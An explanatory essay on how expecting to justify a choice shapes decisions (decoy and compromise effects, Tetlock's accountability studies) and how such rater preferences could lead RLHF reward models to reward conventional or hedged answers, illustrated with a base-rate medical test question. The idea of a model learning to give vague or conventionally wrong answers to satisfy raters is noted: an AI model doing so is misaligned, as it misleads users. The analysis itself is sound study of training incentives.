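# Preference for easily justified answers among accountable raters, and what it rewards in AI outputs

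## What does it mean to prefer the option that is easiest to justify?

People sometimes choose the option they could most easily defend, even when they would have chosen another if they didn't expect to have to explain their choice. Psychologists and consumer researchers have studied this tendency for decades, mostly through small hypothetical purchases. It also matters for AI because developers train language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) partly on people's choices between answers. If those people prefer the answers that are easiest to defend, the models may learn to produce such answers.

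Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain or defend a judgment to an audience, meaning someone who will evaluate it, such as a manager, a spouse or a quality reviewer. The person judging may or may not know the audience's views. Justifiability is how easily a person can defend a choice to an audience, regardless of how good the choice is. Good options tend to have good arguments behind them, so merit and justifiability usually go together, but the interesting cases are those where the easiest option to defend isn't the best one.

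### Choosing by reasons

Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, contrasted two ways of explaining a decision. Value-based accounts, the usual kind in economics, assign a number to each option and assume that people choose the highest. Reason-based accounts, more familiar from history and law, explain a decision by the balance of arguments for and against each option. They proposed that people facing a hard choice look for reasons, and construct them where necessary, to settle the conflict and to justify the choice to themselves and others. In this account, people rely on the best available reasons only when they are in doubt, because someone with a clear preference does not need an argument to decide.

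Shafir and colleagues concede that the account has an obvious weakness. Almost anything can count as a reason, so an observer can rationalise any decision after the fact. Asking people for their reasons does not fully solve this, because people are sometimes unaware of what moved them and offer spurious explanations. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989), an earlier paper by one of the three, illustrates the difficulty with a loaf of bread. If a shopper buys a loaf because it tastes good, one can say that it has the higher value to her or that it is easier to justify, and the second description adds nothing to the first. Reasons explain something new only when the option that is easiest to justify is not the one the chooser values most.

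Simonson found that a product's relation to the other options can give a buyer a way to justify choosing it, without changing anything about the product itself. The product may be in the middle of the range, for example, or clearly better than the one next to it. The table shows two effects based on this idea, each with a set of options that Simonson used.

| Effect | Original pair | Option added | Option that should gain | What the chooser can now say |
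|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction effect | Beer at $1.90, quality 65; beer at $2.80, quality 75 | Beer at $3.10, quality 75 | The $2.80 beer | "It costs less than the $3.10 beer and is just as good" |
| Compromise effect | Television at $299, picture quality 80; television at $350, picture quality 85 | Television at $503, picture quality 100 | The $350 television | "It is the one in the middle" |

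In the attraction effect, an option gains share when a clearly worse version of it, the decoy, is added. With only two beers on offer, the buyer has to weigh 90 cents against ten points of quality, and may not know how. Adding a $3.10 beer doesn't help her weigh them, and she has no reason to buy it, but she can now justify choosing the $2.80 beer because it is clearly better than the $3.10 one. Most value-based models rule out this effect because they assume that adding an option can never raise the share of an existing one.

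In the compromise effect, an option gains share when it becomes the middle one of those offered. Simonson predicted only that the $350 television would gain share relative to the $299 one, because the new television could take buyers from both.

Simonson argues that an audience affects the choice because people are usually less sure of other people's tastes than of their own. A buyer who defends the better beer by saying that quality matters more than price may not convince an audience that cares about price, but any audience can accept "same quality, lower price". The middle option is safe for a different reason. It is never very far from whichever extreme the audience prefers, so its worst possible error is the smallest. Simonson therefore expected accountability to strengthen both the attraction effect and the compromise effect, and his experiments supported this more firmly for the attraction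 effect. The argument applies to audiences whose views are unknown, since a buyer who knows that her husband likes cheap beer can simply buy it.

Simonson also distinguished between decisions the chooser gets to explain and decisions other people judge without hearing or attending to the reasons. The second situation arises often, and the chooser then has to guess how the choice alone will look. A middle option may look safe to others but be awkward to argue for, since it is not the best at anything. An option with an excellent argument behind it may look foolish to anyone who has not heard the argument. The effect of accountability on a person's choices may therefore depend a good deal on whether she gets to explain them.

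Simonson notes that people also justify decisions to themselves, even without an audience, out of self-esteem, fear of regret, or a wish to see themselves as rational, and that they tend to adopt the standards others would apply. Comparing people who expect to defend a choice with people who do not can therefore measure only the added effect of an outside audience.

### How raters' choices train a language model

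A rater is a person who compares or scores AI answers for training or evaluation. Raters' choices influence a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then collect raters' judgments and use them to build a second model, the reward model. Finally, they use the reward model to train the language model further.

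The rater takes part in the middle step. She sees a question and two candidate answers, and says which is better. The developers use many such comparisons to train the reward model to predict which answer raters would prefer. The model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores so that the answers raters picked tend to score higher than the ones they didn't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that only the difference between two scores is meaningful, because a comparison shows which answer a rater preferred but not how good either one was.

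In the last step, the reward model replaces the raters. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that discourages the language model from changing too much from where it started. The reward model scores answers that no rater ever saw, and whatever it learned from the raters, good or bad, affects how the language model answers.

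*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes the standard set-up for training a reward model, in which each record holds a question, the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. The record does not include the rater's reason. One rater may have chosen an answer because she checked it and found it was true, and another because she thought a reviewer would be less likely to question it, but their records would be identical. Developers can collect other kinds of feedback, including written critiques, but the comparison alone does not distinguish merit from justifiability. Random errors by individual raters mostly add noise to the reward model's scores, while a preference shared by many raters shifts the scores in one direction. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that later training can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model.

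Unlike shoppers choosing a beer, raters choose on behalf of other people, and many of the questions they see have a right answer. An example with a right answer is therefore more useful than another choice between televisions.

### One question, three answers

A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it detects every case, but also comes back positive for 5% of people who do not have the disease. Someone tests positive. What is the chance that this person has the disease?

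The sum is easier to follow in numbers of people than in percentages, a point that *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* traces to work by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage in 1995. Take 100,000 people:

- 100 of them have the disease, and all 100 test positive.
- 99,900 do not have it, and 5% of these, or 4,995 people, test positive anyway.
- That makes 5,095 positive results, of which 100 belong to people who are ill.

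The chance is 100 divided by 5,095, or about 2%. Bayes' rule, the general formula for such problems, gives the same figure. It divides the share of people who are ill and test positive by the share of all people who test positive:

(0.001 × 1) ÷ (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

Most alarms are false because healthy people outnumber ill people by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces far more false alarms than there are real cases. The calculation assumes that the person comes from the general population, with no symptoms or other reason to suspect illness.

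That answer can be compared with two others, the first of which is "95%". Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care almost exactly this question, and their median answer was 95%. An answer is conventional if most people in the audience would expect it, whether it is right or wrong. For an audience of clinicians like these, 95% is the conventional answer, and 2% would be a surprise.

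It is easy to see where the number comes from. The test errs on 5% of healthy people, so it feels natural to conclude that a positive result has a 5% chance of being wrong. But 5% is the share of healthy people who test positive, and the question asks about the share of positive people who are healthy. The slip lets the rarity of the disease drop out of the sum altogether. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, and Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, treat it as one of the two most prominent errors in problems of this kind. (The other is to mistake the share of ill people who test positive for the share of positive people who are ill, which in this example would give 100%.)

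The remaining answer, "probably high, but it depends", is hedged, meaning it is qualified so that it commits to little. Its author can claim some credit whether the truth is 95% or 60%, and can point to "it depends" if the truth is 2%.

Hedging in this sense is different from stating a real uncertainty accurately. The meaning of a positive result does depend on other facts, but an answer can state them. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* describes a prenatal screening test for chromosomal conditions. Among young mothers, where about 1 pregnancy in 1,000 is affected, a positive result means roughly a 2% chance that the condition is present; in a relatively high-risk group, it means a 34% chance. A reply such as "about 2% for someone from the general population, and more for someone with symptoms" is qualified, but a reader can check it and act on it, which she can't do with "it depends"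 alone. The disease question also gives all the figures, so there is little left for the answer to depend on.

Here, 2% is a correct but unusual answer, meaning that the audience would not expect it and that defending it takes effort. The defense is only three lines of arithmetic, but someone has to be willing to read them.

### Two claims

The idea that accountability shapes what raters reward contains two separate claims:

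1. Accountable raters favour conventional answers. Faced with "2%" and "95%", raters who expect to defend their choice will pick "95%" more often than raters who do not.
2. Accountable raters favour hedged answers. Faced with "2%" and "probably high, but it depends", raters who expect to defend their choice will pick the hedged answer more often than raters who do not.

Both claims are about the effect of accountability. A rater who has never heard of base rates may sincerely believe the answer is 95% and will choose it with or without an audience. Her mistake is a problem for training, but accountability did not cause it. The more relevant rater is one who is in doubt, perhaps because she has done the sum, got 2%, and finds the result hard to believe. On the reason-based account, an easy justification could sway her.

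The claims also rest on different motives. A conventional answer comes with a justification that the audience already accepts, while a hedged answer protects the rater as a middle option does, by keeping the worst possible error small. Shafir and colleagues retell a story of Thomas Schelling's that fits the second motive rather well. Schelling went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia for his children, found two attractive ones and could not decide between them. He went home with neither, though he would happily have bought either had it been the only one in the shop. Preferring "it depends" to any definite figure may be a similar way of not deciding, but the analogy is limited because a rater who picks a hedged answer has still made a choice that somebody can question.

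Either claim could be true without the other. The answer "95%" is conventional but not hedged, while "possibly quite low, though it is hard to be sure" is hedged but would surprise most of the clinicians in the survey. The hedged answer in the example ("probably high") leans the conventional way, so a rater who picks it over "2%" might prefer it for its direction or for its hedging. Finding out which would require offering her hedged answers that lean in both directions. In fields where the audience expects caution, the hedged answer is the conventional one, so a single choice could not separate the two claims.

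Favouring conventional answers is also often sensible. Most true things are what most people expect, so a rater with two minutes and no means of checking will usually do well to choose the generally held answer. Even the reasoning behind "95%" works in some settings. That figure would be about right for the test in the example if half the people taking it were ill. Hefter and colleagues cite a similar calculation by Germany's public health institute for a rapid coronavirus test, in which a positive result meant a 2% chance of infection when 5 people in 10,000 had the virus, and 81.6% when 1 in 10 did. The assumption that a positive test probably means you have the virus was therefore right only at the higher infection rate. A preference for conventional answers does harm when the conventional answer is wrong, and the outcome in those cases may depend on whether the rater's audience sees the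 arithmetic or only her choice.

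## Do people who expect to justify a choice pick the compromise?

A pilot study supported Simonson's prediction that accountability would strengthen the compromise effect, but a larger study did not. He had better evidence that accountability strengthens the attraction effect, although later researchers have questioned how often that effect occurs outside the laboratory.

### Simonson's choice experiments

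In the pilot, 147 students in a marketing class made hypothetical purchases from small sets of products. Most sets contained either a decoy or a middle option. Simonson told some students that the class would evaluate their individual choices and might ask them for a justification, and he promised the others complete confidentiality. Both groups favoured an option more when it was in the middle, but this effect was significantly stronger among the accountable students. Accountability also strengthened the attraction effect.

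Study 1 repeated the comparison with 372 students at three universities. They imagined they were shopping for themselves and chose from 12 sets. The accountable students printed their names on the questionnaire and initialled each page of choices. Simonson told them a booklet would list everyone's choices by surname for the class to evaluate.

He measured the attraction effect by comparing an option's share when the decoy was a worse version of that option with its share when the decoy was a worse version of the rival. The table gives both shares for the two beers and two cars he used.

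| Option | Confidential: decoy favours it / favours rival | Gap | Accountable: decoy favours it / favours rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 beer, quality 65 | 42% / 26% | 16 | 44% / 11% | 33 |
| $2.80 beer, quality 75 | 67% / 57% | 10 | 87% / 53% | 34 |
| Car, 24 mpg, ride quality 83 | 59% / 29% | 30 | 65% / 17% | 48 |
| Car, 33 mpg, ride quality 73 | 69% / 31% | 38 | 83% / 34% | 49 |

The gap was wider among accountable students for all four options, by about 17 points on average. But a beer can gain share only from the other beer or the decoy, so the four rows are closer to two independent results than to four.

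The effect of accountability also depended on which beer the decoy favoured. When it favoured the better beer, accountable students chose that beer 20 points more often than the others did, but when it favoured the cheap beer, they chose the cheap beer only 2 points more often. Simonson's explanation is that many students guessed, without knowing their classmates' tastes, that their classmates would approve of someone who bought quality. For the cheap beer, that guess seems to have cancelled most of the decoy's effect.

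Simonson then fitted a logit model, which estimates how much each feature of an option raises the odds that someone will choose it. The model adjusted for how important each student had said the attributes were. Clearly beating another option had a coefficient of 1.17, which multiplies the odds by about 3.2. Accountability added 0.44 (standard error 0.19), raising the multiplier to about 5. Being the middle option had a coefficient of 0.63, a multiplier of about 1.9, and accountability barely changed this, adding 0.05 (standard error 0.11).

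On average, an option's share among the students was 17.5 points larger when it was the compromise, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of 11 cases. Accountability increased that gain by only 2.6 points on average, and the increase came from mouthwash. Two of the three mouthwashes showed increases of 24 and 15 points, while the average change for the other eight options was slightly below zero. For the $350 television described earlier, the gain was 7 points smaller among accountable students than among the rest.

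The 95% confidence interval around the 0.05 runs from about −0.17 to 0.27, so accountability could still moderately increase the choice of compromises. This interval also overlaps with the one for the attraction effect, so Study 1 doesn't clearly establish that accountability affects the two effects differently.

Simonson suggests in two footnotes that the result may have been weak because the instructions did less to convince students at two of the three universities that they would have to justify their choices. Across the whole sample, accountable students rated the likelihood of having to do so at only 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.2 for the others. At the experimenter's own university, where the instructions worked better, accountability significantly strengthened the compromise effect.

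The explanation is plausible, but it relies on one part of the sample, which Simonson singled out to account for a disappointing overall result. Students at his own university may have differed from the others in ways besides how seriously they took the instructions. And the same instructions were strong enough to increase the attraction effect when he analysed all three universities together.

### Less open to criticism, but no easier to justify

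Study 2 suggests why an audience might increase preference for the middle option less than for the option that beats a decoy. Simonson asked 100 psychology students to rate how likely a marketing class was to criticise someone who chose each option, and how difficult the choice would be to justify. The students also judged the options in pairs, with the decoy or one of the extremes removed. This let Simonson separate the effect of an option's position from the appeal of its price or quality.

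The students expected less criticism for choosing an option that clearly beat another, and they thought that choice would be easier to justify. They also expected less criticism for choosing a compromise, but they did not think it would be easier to justify. This fits Simonson's point that a middle option is awkward to argue for.

He also asked whom they would be more likely to criticise: a student who tends to choose middle options or one who tends to avoid them. Sixty-five said the one who avoids them, and 35 said the one who chooses them. Some respondents described people who pick the middle as "wishy washy" or "settling for mediocrity". So the middle option is safer than the extremes, but some audiences will still think less of a person for choosing it.

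Later authors have tended to repeat the prediction rather than this finding. *Context Effects without Context* (2005), for example, says that a compromise "might be easiest to justify" for a consumer who is unsure which attribute matters more. Simonson uses almost the same words in his own article, but he does so when setting out his theory, before the experiments. Connolly and Reb (2011), in *Regret Aversion in Reason-Based Choice*, cite him for the finding that reason-based effects in general are stronger among people who expect to justify their decisions, though Simonson's own abstract makes the same claim about both effects.

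For compromises, the claim rests on the pilot and on one university's share of Study 1. It is weaker than the usual citation implies.

In his last study, Simonson looked at how people reach these choices. He asked 23 graduate students to think aloud as they chose, and dropped two who repeatedly failed to. Students who chose the compromise usually talked for longer, with 71% of their transcripts longer than the median, against 32% for those who chose an extreme. Those who chose the compromise were also more likely to say the decision was difficult, and most gave the option's position as their reason, in phrases such as "I'll take the middle alternative".

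One student's choice between supermarkets shows how a decoy can change a decision. Before the task, the student had rated the importance of distance at 10 and variety at 4. They first chose supermarket A, which was the closest, but switched to C after noticing that it had more items than B and was half a mile nearer. C was still farther away than A, and by the student's own ratings, distance should have mattered most.

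Simonson concludes that people compare the options properly, fail to reach a clear preference, and then use the easy argument to break the tie. The long transcripts count against the idea that people are lazy and use the decoy or the middle position as a shortcut. So do the times from Study 1, where the accountable group spent 25.7 minutes on the questionnaire and the confidential group 23.0. On Simonson's account, extra thought does not necessarily lead to a better decision. Study 3 had no accountable group, though, so it is evidence about how people settle hard choices and not about what an audience adds.

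### Justifying a choice to others and to oneself

People have to defend hiring decisions more often than their choice of mouthwash. *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* (Connolly, Reb and Kausel, 2013) describes a hiring experiment by Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006). Participants acted as a manager choosing a salesperson for a retail company. The experimenters said that the case was real and that they knew how each candidate had later performed. The decoy influenced participants only when they expected to be accountable for the decision.

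A hiring decision can turn out to be wrong, unlike a taste in beer. Connolly and colleagues suggest that this may make people think about how to justify their choice, even without being told to. They therefore tested both kinds of task in an experiment where 242 business students chose either a job for themselves or a plant manager for a company.

Each student saw three options with scores on two attributes. In the hiring task, candidate A had 5 for the interview and 80 for a work sample, and candidate B had 7 and 66. The third candidate, the decoy, was a worse version of either B, with 7 and 54, or A, with 4 and 80. The decoy was meant to help the candidate it was a worse version of, called the target. Since A and B were each the target for about half the students, targets would receive about 50% of the choices if decoys had no influence.

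A control group received no special instructions. The accountable group read that they would have to write a short essay explaining their decision, that a graduate student would evaluate it, and that the researchers would interview some of them. A third group read a reminder that they might regret their choice. The table gives the share of each group that chose the target.

| Task | Control | Accountable | Reminded of regret |
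|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a job | 70.7% | 70.0% | 45.0% |
| Choosing a manager | 65.9% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| Both tasks | 68.3% | 76.2% | 41.3% |

The accountable group and the controls did not differ significantly overall (76% against 68%) or in the hiring task, where the difference was nearly 17 points (p = 0.13). In an earlier description of what appears to be the same experiment, Connolly and Reb wrote that accountability significantly strengthened the effect in one of the tasks. The 2013 article calls the result "at best a weak replication" of what Slaughter and his co-authors found. The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that telling people they would have to explain themselves did not make them any less susceptible to the decoy.

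The study may have missed a real effect. Only 49% of the accountable group said afterwards that they had expected to explain their choice, compared with 20% of the controls. With one of the two decoys, 35 of 40 controls already chose the target, which left little room for an increase, and all 40 accountable students chose it. With the other decoy, accountability made almost no difference (21 of 42 controls and 21 of 40 accountable students chose the target). Connolly and colleagues also point out that their instructions combined being evaluated with having to give reasons, two things that Simonson and Nowlis had found in 2000 to have opposite effects.

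Of the 39 accountable students who did expect to explain themselves, 37 chose the target. This resembles the result at Simonson's own university, where accountability also seemed to matter more among people who took it seriously. Both results share a weakness, because the researchers randomized who received the instructions but not who believed them. Students who read carefully enough to remember the essay may also have read carefully enough to spot the decoy.

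#### Who noticed the decoy

After choosing, the students described in their own words how they had decided. In the accountable group, 38% pointed out that the decoy was clearly worse than the target, compared with 15% of controls and 14% of those reminded of regret. Across all three groups, 53 students pointed this out, and 52 of them chose the target. Of the 189 who did not mention it, 98 (52%) chose the target, about what one would expect without a decoy.

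Accountability may lead people to look for an argument, find one in the decoy, and choose because of it. The evidence fits this explanation but can't establish it. The students wrote their accounts after choosing, so some may have chosen the target for another reason and only then noticed how well the decoy justified it. Accountable students also wrote much more, roughly 40 words on average compared with a dozen for controls, and a longer account is more likely to mention any given consideration. Connolly and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

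The accountable students also gave better reasons more often. Sixty percent said they had picked the option that scored higher on the attribute they cared about more, compared with 38% of controls. Having to explain their choices seems to have led students to give more arguments of both kinds, including the weak one about the decoy.

#### A stricter audience

Reminding students of regret produced the largest change in the experiment. It brought the target's share down to 41%, not significantly different from 50%, so the decoy effect disappeared. Connolly and colleagues think this happened because the reminder made students justify the choice to themselves. Students reminded of regret rated their concern with doing so at 4.42 on a five-point scale, against 3.48 for controls. Accountable students were no more concerned with this than controls, but were more concerned with justifying the choice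 to someone else (3.68 against 2.96).

Each extra point of concern with justifying the choice to others was associated with 44% higher odds of choosing the target, and each extra point of concern with justifying it to oneself with 38% lower odds. The authors interpret this to mean that "I picked a winner" is good enough for an outsider but not for someone who imagines living with the decision. Simonson had supposed that a decoy helps people justify a choice to themselves as well as to others. The regret result suggests that it does so only if they don't examine the argument closely.

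The result is hard to explain by some other accounts of the attraction effect alone. In these accounts, a decoy changes how the target's scores look, so a candidate with 5 for the interview seems less weak next to one with 4. But all three groups saw the same scores, and a warning about regret still removed the decoy's influence.

Accountable people who rely on a decoy may be preparing for an audience that is easier to satisfy than the one they will face. Connolly and Reb asked 32 students, from the same population as the students in the experiments, to rate several ways of making a choice from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning less reasonable. Being swayed by a decoy scored 3.07, while choosing the option that was better on the most important attribute scored 1.86. The students thought being swayed by a decoy was distinctly less reasonable, although its score was only near the middle of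 the scale.

### How reliable are the effects themselves?

Accountability can strengthen the attraction effect only where people are already prone to it. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) noticed in *The Limits of Attraction* that nearly all published demonstrations of the effect described products in numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2. They ran 38 studies, most with products that people could see, touch or taste.

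In one experiment, people sampled cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a soft drink made from powder. Some were also offered a decoy, grape Kool-Aid at half strength. With the decoy, the normal grape drink's share fell from 53% to 39%, a difference just short of statistical significance. On the usual account, the decoy should have made the normal grape drink more attractive.

Other studies changed only how the options were presented. When people chose between gambles with the chances of winning written as percentages, adding a decoy raised the target's share from 21% to 37%. When a shaded wheel showed the same chances, the decoy raised the share only from 34% to 35%. Similarly, when people chose between televisions, the decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% if picture quality was given as a number, but lowered it if a photograph replaced the number.

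Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of five studies that described the options only in numbers, and in two of five that added a picture or a verbal description. They found none in the remaining 27 studies, where people could experience at least one attribute directly. They argue that a decoy works through an exact comparison, which numbers make easy. People can readily see that $2.80 is less than $3.10 for the same quality score, but they can't compare cherry and grape that way.

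Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce some well-known results. In a 2004 experiment with 59 business students, a decoy had raised the share choosing an expensive subscription from 43% to 72%. Frederick's team tried it on 515 people at a picnic and later on 2,003 people online, and found no attraction effect either time.

Yang and Lynn (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*. They tried to produce the effect 91 times, across 23 product classes, and obtained 11 reliable effects. That number is higher than the four or five expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold, but low for an effect that textbooks present as robust.

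However, *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) reported both the attraction effect and the compromise effect when people judged rectangles by eye. Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate the attraction effect with rectangles, but *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2022) cites several studies in which people show a smaller version of it when judging the size of shapes. It adds that researchers have found the effect in animals, which cannot read numbers. Castillo replicated the attraction effect with a more refined design, but found that it was smaller than earlier reports suggested and that no existing explanation fully accounted for it.

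If the attraction effect does occur with rectangles and in animals, it cannot depend entirely on a search for reasons, since animals presumably don't prepare to defend their choices. Trueblood et al. write that their results challenge the explanations consumer researchers have offered. The reason-based account could still be right about what an audience adds, because an effect that occurs in private can have an additional cause in public. But the attraction effect alone is not good evidence that someone was looking for a justification.

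The finding on regret is also less secure than the 2013 article suggests. Connolly and colleagues first obtained it in an experiment with 62 students, where 87% of controls and 61.5% of those reminded of regret chose the target. Xiao (2021) repeated that experiment in *Revisiting the decoy effect*. The decoy effect appeared again but was much smaller, and there was too little evidence to say that thinking about regret reduced it. Xiao suggests that the original study, and possibly many others in the field, had too few participants. The smaller decoy effect may also explain the lack of a clear regret result, since the reminder had less of an effect to reduce.

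The replication covered only the earlier experiment, which had no accountable group. *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists it as the article's only replication, with a mixed outcome. The comparison between accountable students and controls is therefore still based on the original 242 students.

Frederick and colleagues and Yang and Lynn tested the attraction effect, not the compromise effect, so their failures to find it don't count directly against the appeal of middle options. That appeal was also large in Simonson's experiments, regardless of how accountability affected it. But he too described every product in numbers, and an option can only be in the middle if people can put the options in order. People can easily order prices and quality scores, but they couldn't say which of two Kool-Aid flavours is more extreme or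 what would lie between them.

### From products to answers

Simonson's findings cannot apply directly to the standard comparison of two AI answers, because a pair has no middle option or decoy. The underlying tendency to settle a difficult choice with the argument an audience is most likely to accept might still apply. That is an inference, because these experiments test the tendency only through the effects of adding a third option.

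The effects could arise more directly when raters rank several answers at once. In the earlier example, the correct answer was 2% and the conventional one was 95%. Suppose a third answer is "about 50%". A rater torn between the other two may find this compromise the safest choice, even though it is wrong. The $350 television, by contrast, is a good purchase.

Consumer experiments cannot detect this kind of harm. No individual student in Simonson's studies made a mistake by choosing the $2.80 beer, since some presumably liked it best. He could show that something had gone wrong only by comparing groups, whose preferences shifted when he added an option that should have made no difference. If answers were right or wrong, a researcher could count the errors of accountable and unaccountable raters directly. The experiment by Slaughter and his co-authors comes closest to this, because some candidates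 had in fact performed better than others. But Connolly and colleagues report from it that the decoy influenced accountable participants, which does not tell us whether they hired worse salespeople.

The rectangles are relevant because one really is larger than another. If a decoy can influence judgments of size, it can influence people even when a question has a right answer. However, these effects were small, and one team failed to reproduce them.

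The form of the options also matters. The results of Frederick and colleagues give some reason to expect weaker effects among raters than among Simonson's students, because raters mostly read prose, which is closer to tasting a drink than to comparing two columns of numbers. One of their television studies suggests an exception. When people rated the quality of each picture before choosing, the decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%, but it had no significant effect when they gave their ratings afterwards. A similar study with gambles found no effect in either order. If the television result holds more widely, raters who give each answer a set of scores before choosing one could recreate the conditions in which decoys work.

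Accountability could also be more useful for answers than for products, because a rater can prove that the answer is 2%, while a buyer cannot prove to a stranger that ten points of quality are worth 90 cents. If the rater expects her reviewer to read the proof, she has a good reason to do the calculation and choose the unusual answer. If the reviewer will see only her choice, she is in the situation Simonson's psychology students considered when they rated the risk of criticism, and in their ratings the middle option did have an advantage.

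## When does having to give reasons favour the conventional option, and when the unusual one?

Simonson's accountable students expected to explain their choices and to be judged on them by classmates whose preferences they could only guess. Raters do not always face all three conditions. A rater may know what her reviewer thinks, write down a reason that nobody will read, or have her choice judged without being asked for a reason. Experiments that separate these conditions have had mixed results, with some favouring the conventional option and others the unusual one.

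### Guarding against the worst objection

Simonson expected people who don't know their audience to favour either an argument anyone would accept or the option with the smallest worst-case error. In *Reason-based choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2012) showed that a similar wish to limit the worst error can produce a compromise even without an audience.

They treat a person who has to weigh two criteria as two "selves" who bargain with each other, each caring about one criterion. An option's score on a criterion is the number of available options that are worse by that criterion, so every option has two scores. The selves settle on the option whose lower score is highest. In symbols, the person chooses from the set S the option x that maximises

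min(s₁(x), s₂(x)),

where sᵢ(x) is the number of options in S that criterion i ranks below x. The three televisions from Simonson's experiments show how this works.

| Television | Score on price | Score on picture quality | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $299, quality 80 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $350, quality 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $503, quality 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The $350 television wins. With only the two cheaper sets, each would beat the other on one criterion and lose on the other, so both would have a lower score of 0 and they would tie under the rule. Adding the $503 set breaks the tie because the $350 set then has a win on price.

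The same rule produces the attraction effect. Suppose the third television costs $360 and has a quality of 84, which makes it worse than the $350 set on both. The $350 set now scores 1 on price and 2 on quality. The $299 set still scores 0 on quality, so the $350 set wins again.

The compromise wins because the person judges each television by its lower score. If they added the two scores, every television in the table would total 2, and the middle one would have no advantage. Using the lower score guards against choosing a television that does badly on either criterion, much as Simonson's buyer guards against an audience that cares about the criterion on which their choice is weak.

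De Clippel and Eliaz prove that their rule is the only one that satisfies a set of conditions. One condition is that the person never chooses an option that another beats on both criteria, but others are versions of the attraction and compromise effects themselves. The proof therefore shows that a single, fairly simple procedure could produce both effects, but it is not evidence that people follow that procedure.

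There are reasons to doubt that people follow the rule exactly. It depends only on how the options rank, not on how far apart they are. If a $499 television with a quality of 81 replaced the $350 one, the rule would select it because it is still cheaper than the most expensive set and better than the worst, though hardly anyone would want it. De Clippel and Eliaz acknowledge in a footnote that an option much closer to one extreme may not really be a compromise. Simonson's data give another reason for doubt. If an audience made people follow the rule more closely, both the attraction and compromise effects should grow, but in his larger study only the attraction effect clearly did.

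The mathematics also describes two people who have to agree on an option, and it can easily be extended to a rater who imagines two possible reviewers. Suppose one reviewer would rank the answers to the disease question as 2%, then 50%, then 95%, and the other would rank them in the opposite order. Under the rule, the rater chooses "about 50%", although neither reviewer thinks it is the best answer. The rule gives the two rankings equal weight, which is reasonable for price and quality, but here one reviewer is right and the other is wrong.

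### When people know what the audience thinks

A rater who knows her reviewer's opinion has less need to guard against every objection. The psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed that people who know their audience's view take the easiest course, which is to adopt that view. He called this the acceptability heuristic. He expected people who do not know the audience's view to think harder and try to anticipate objections from several sides, and people who have already committed themselves to a position to spend their effort defending it.

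Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested these predictions with 325 people and four political issues: affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. They promised one group complete confidentiality. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about this person's views, and the rest knew the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

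The experiment also varied the order of the tasks. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before stating their opinions, and half stated their opinions first. Those who were going to have a conversation knew about it before doing either task. The table gives people's average opinions and the average complexity of their thoughts, both on scales from 1 to 7. Higher opinion scores are more liberal.

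| Expected audience | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who wrote down their thoughts before stating their opinions moved towards the audience's view, by about 0.7 points when the audience was liberal and 0.4 when it was conservative. Most participants were liberal, which the authors think made them less willing to move to the right. People who stated their opinions first did not move reliably in either direction.

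This surprised Tetlock and his co-authors, because an automatic shortcut should have worked just as well without the extra time to think. The shifts also shrank, but did not disappear, when the team adjusted for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each person had listed. The team concluded that participants had tried to understand the other person's perspective and had adopted some of it. If so, "heuristic" is a misleading name for what happened here. A rater who comes to share her reviewer's view in this way may sincerely believe that she has judged the answer on its merits.

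#### Seeing both sides

An audience with unknown views changed how people thought more than what they concluded. Among those who wrote their thoughts first, the complexity score rose from 1.56 to 2.05. A score of 1 means considering an issue from only one side. In an example that scored 3, a person "of two minds" about capital punishment found some crimes disgusting enough to deserve it but worried about executing the innocent. An example that scored 5 weighed the interests of victims and criminals and supported the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was beyond doubt.

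The line between a hedged answer and an accurately qualified one falls somewhere between those last two examples. The first contains no commitment, while the second has many conditions but still lets a reader tell what its author would do in a given case. The average was only about 2, so the additional thinking was probably mostly noticing that there was another side.

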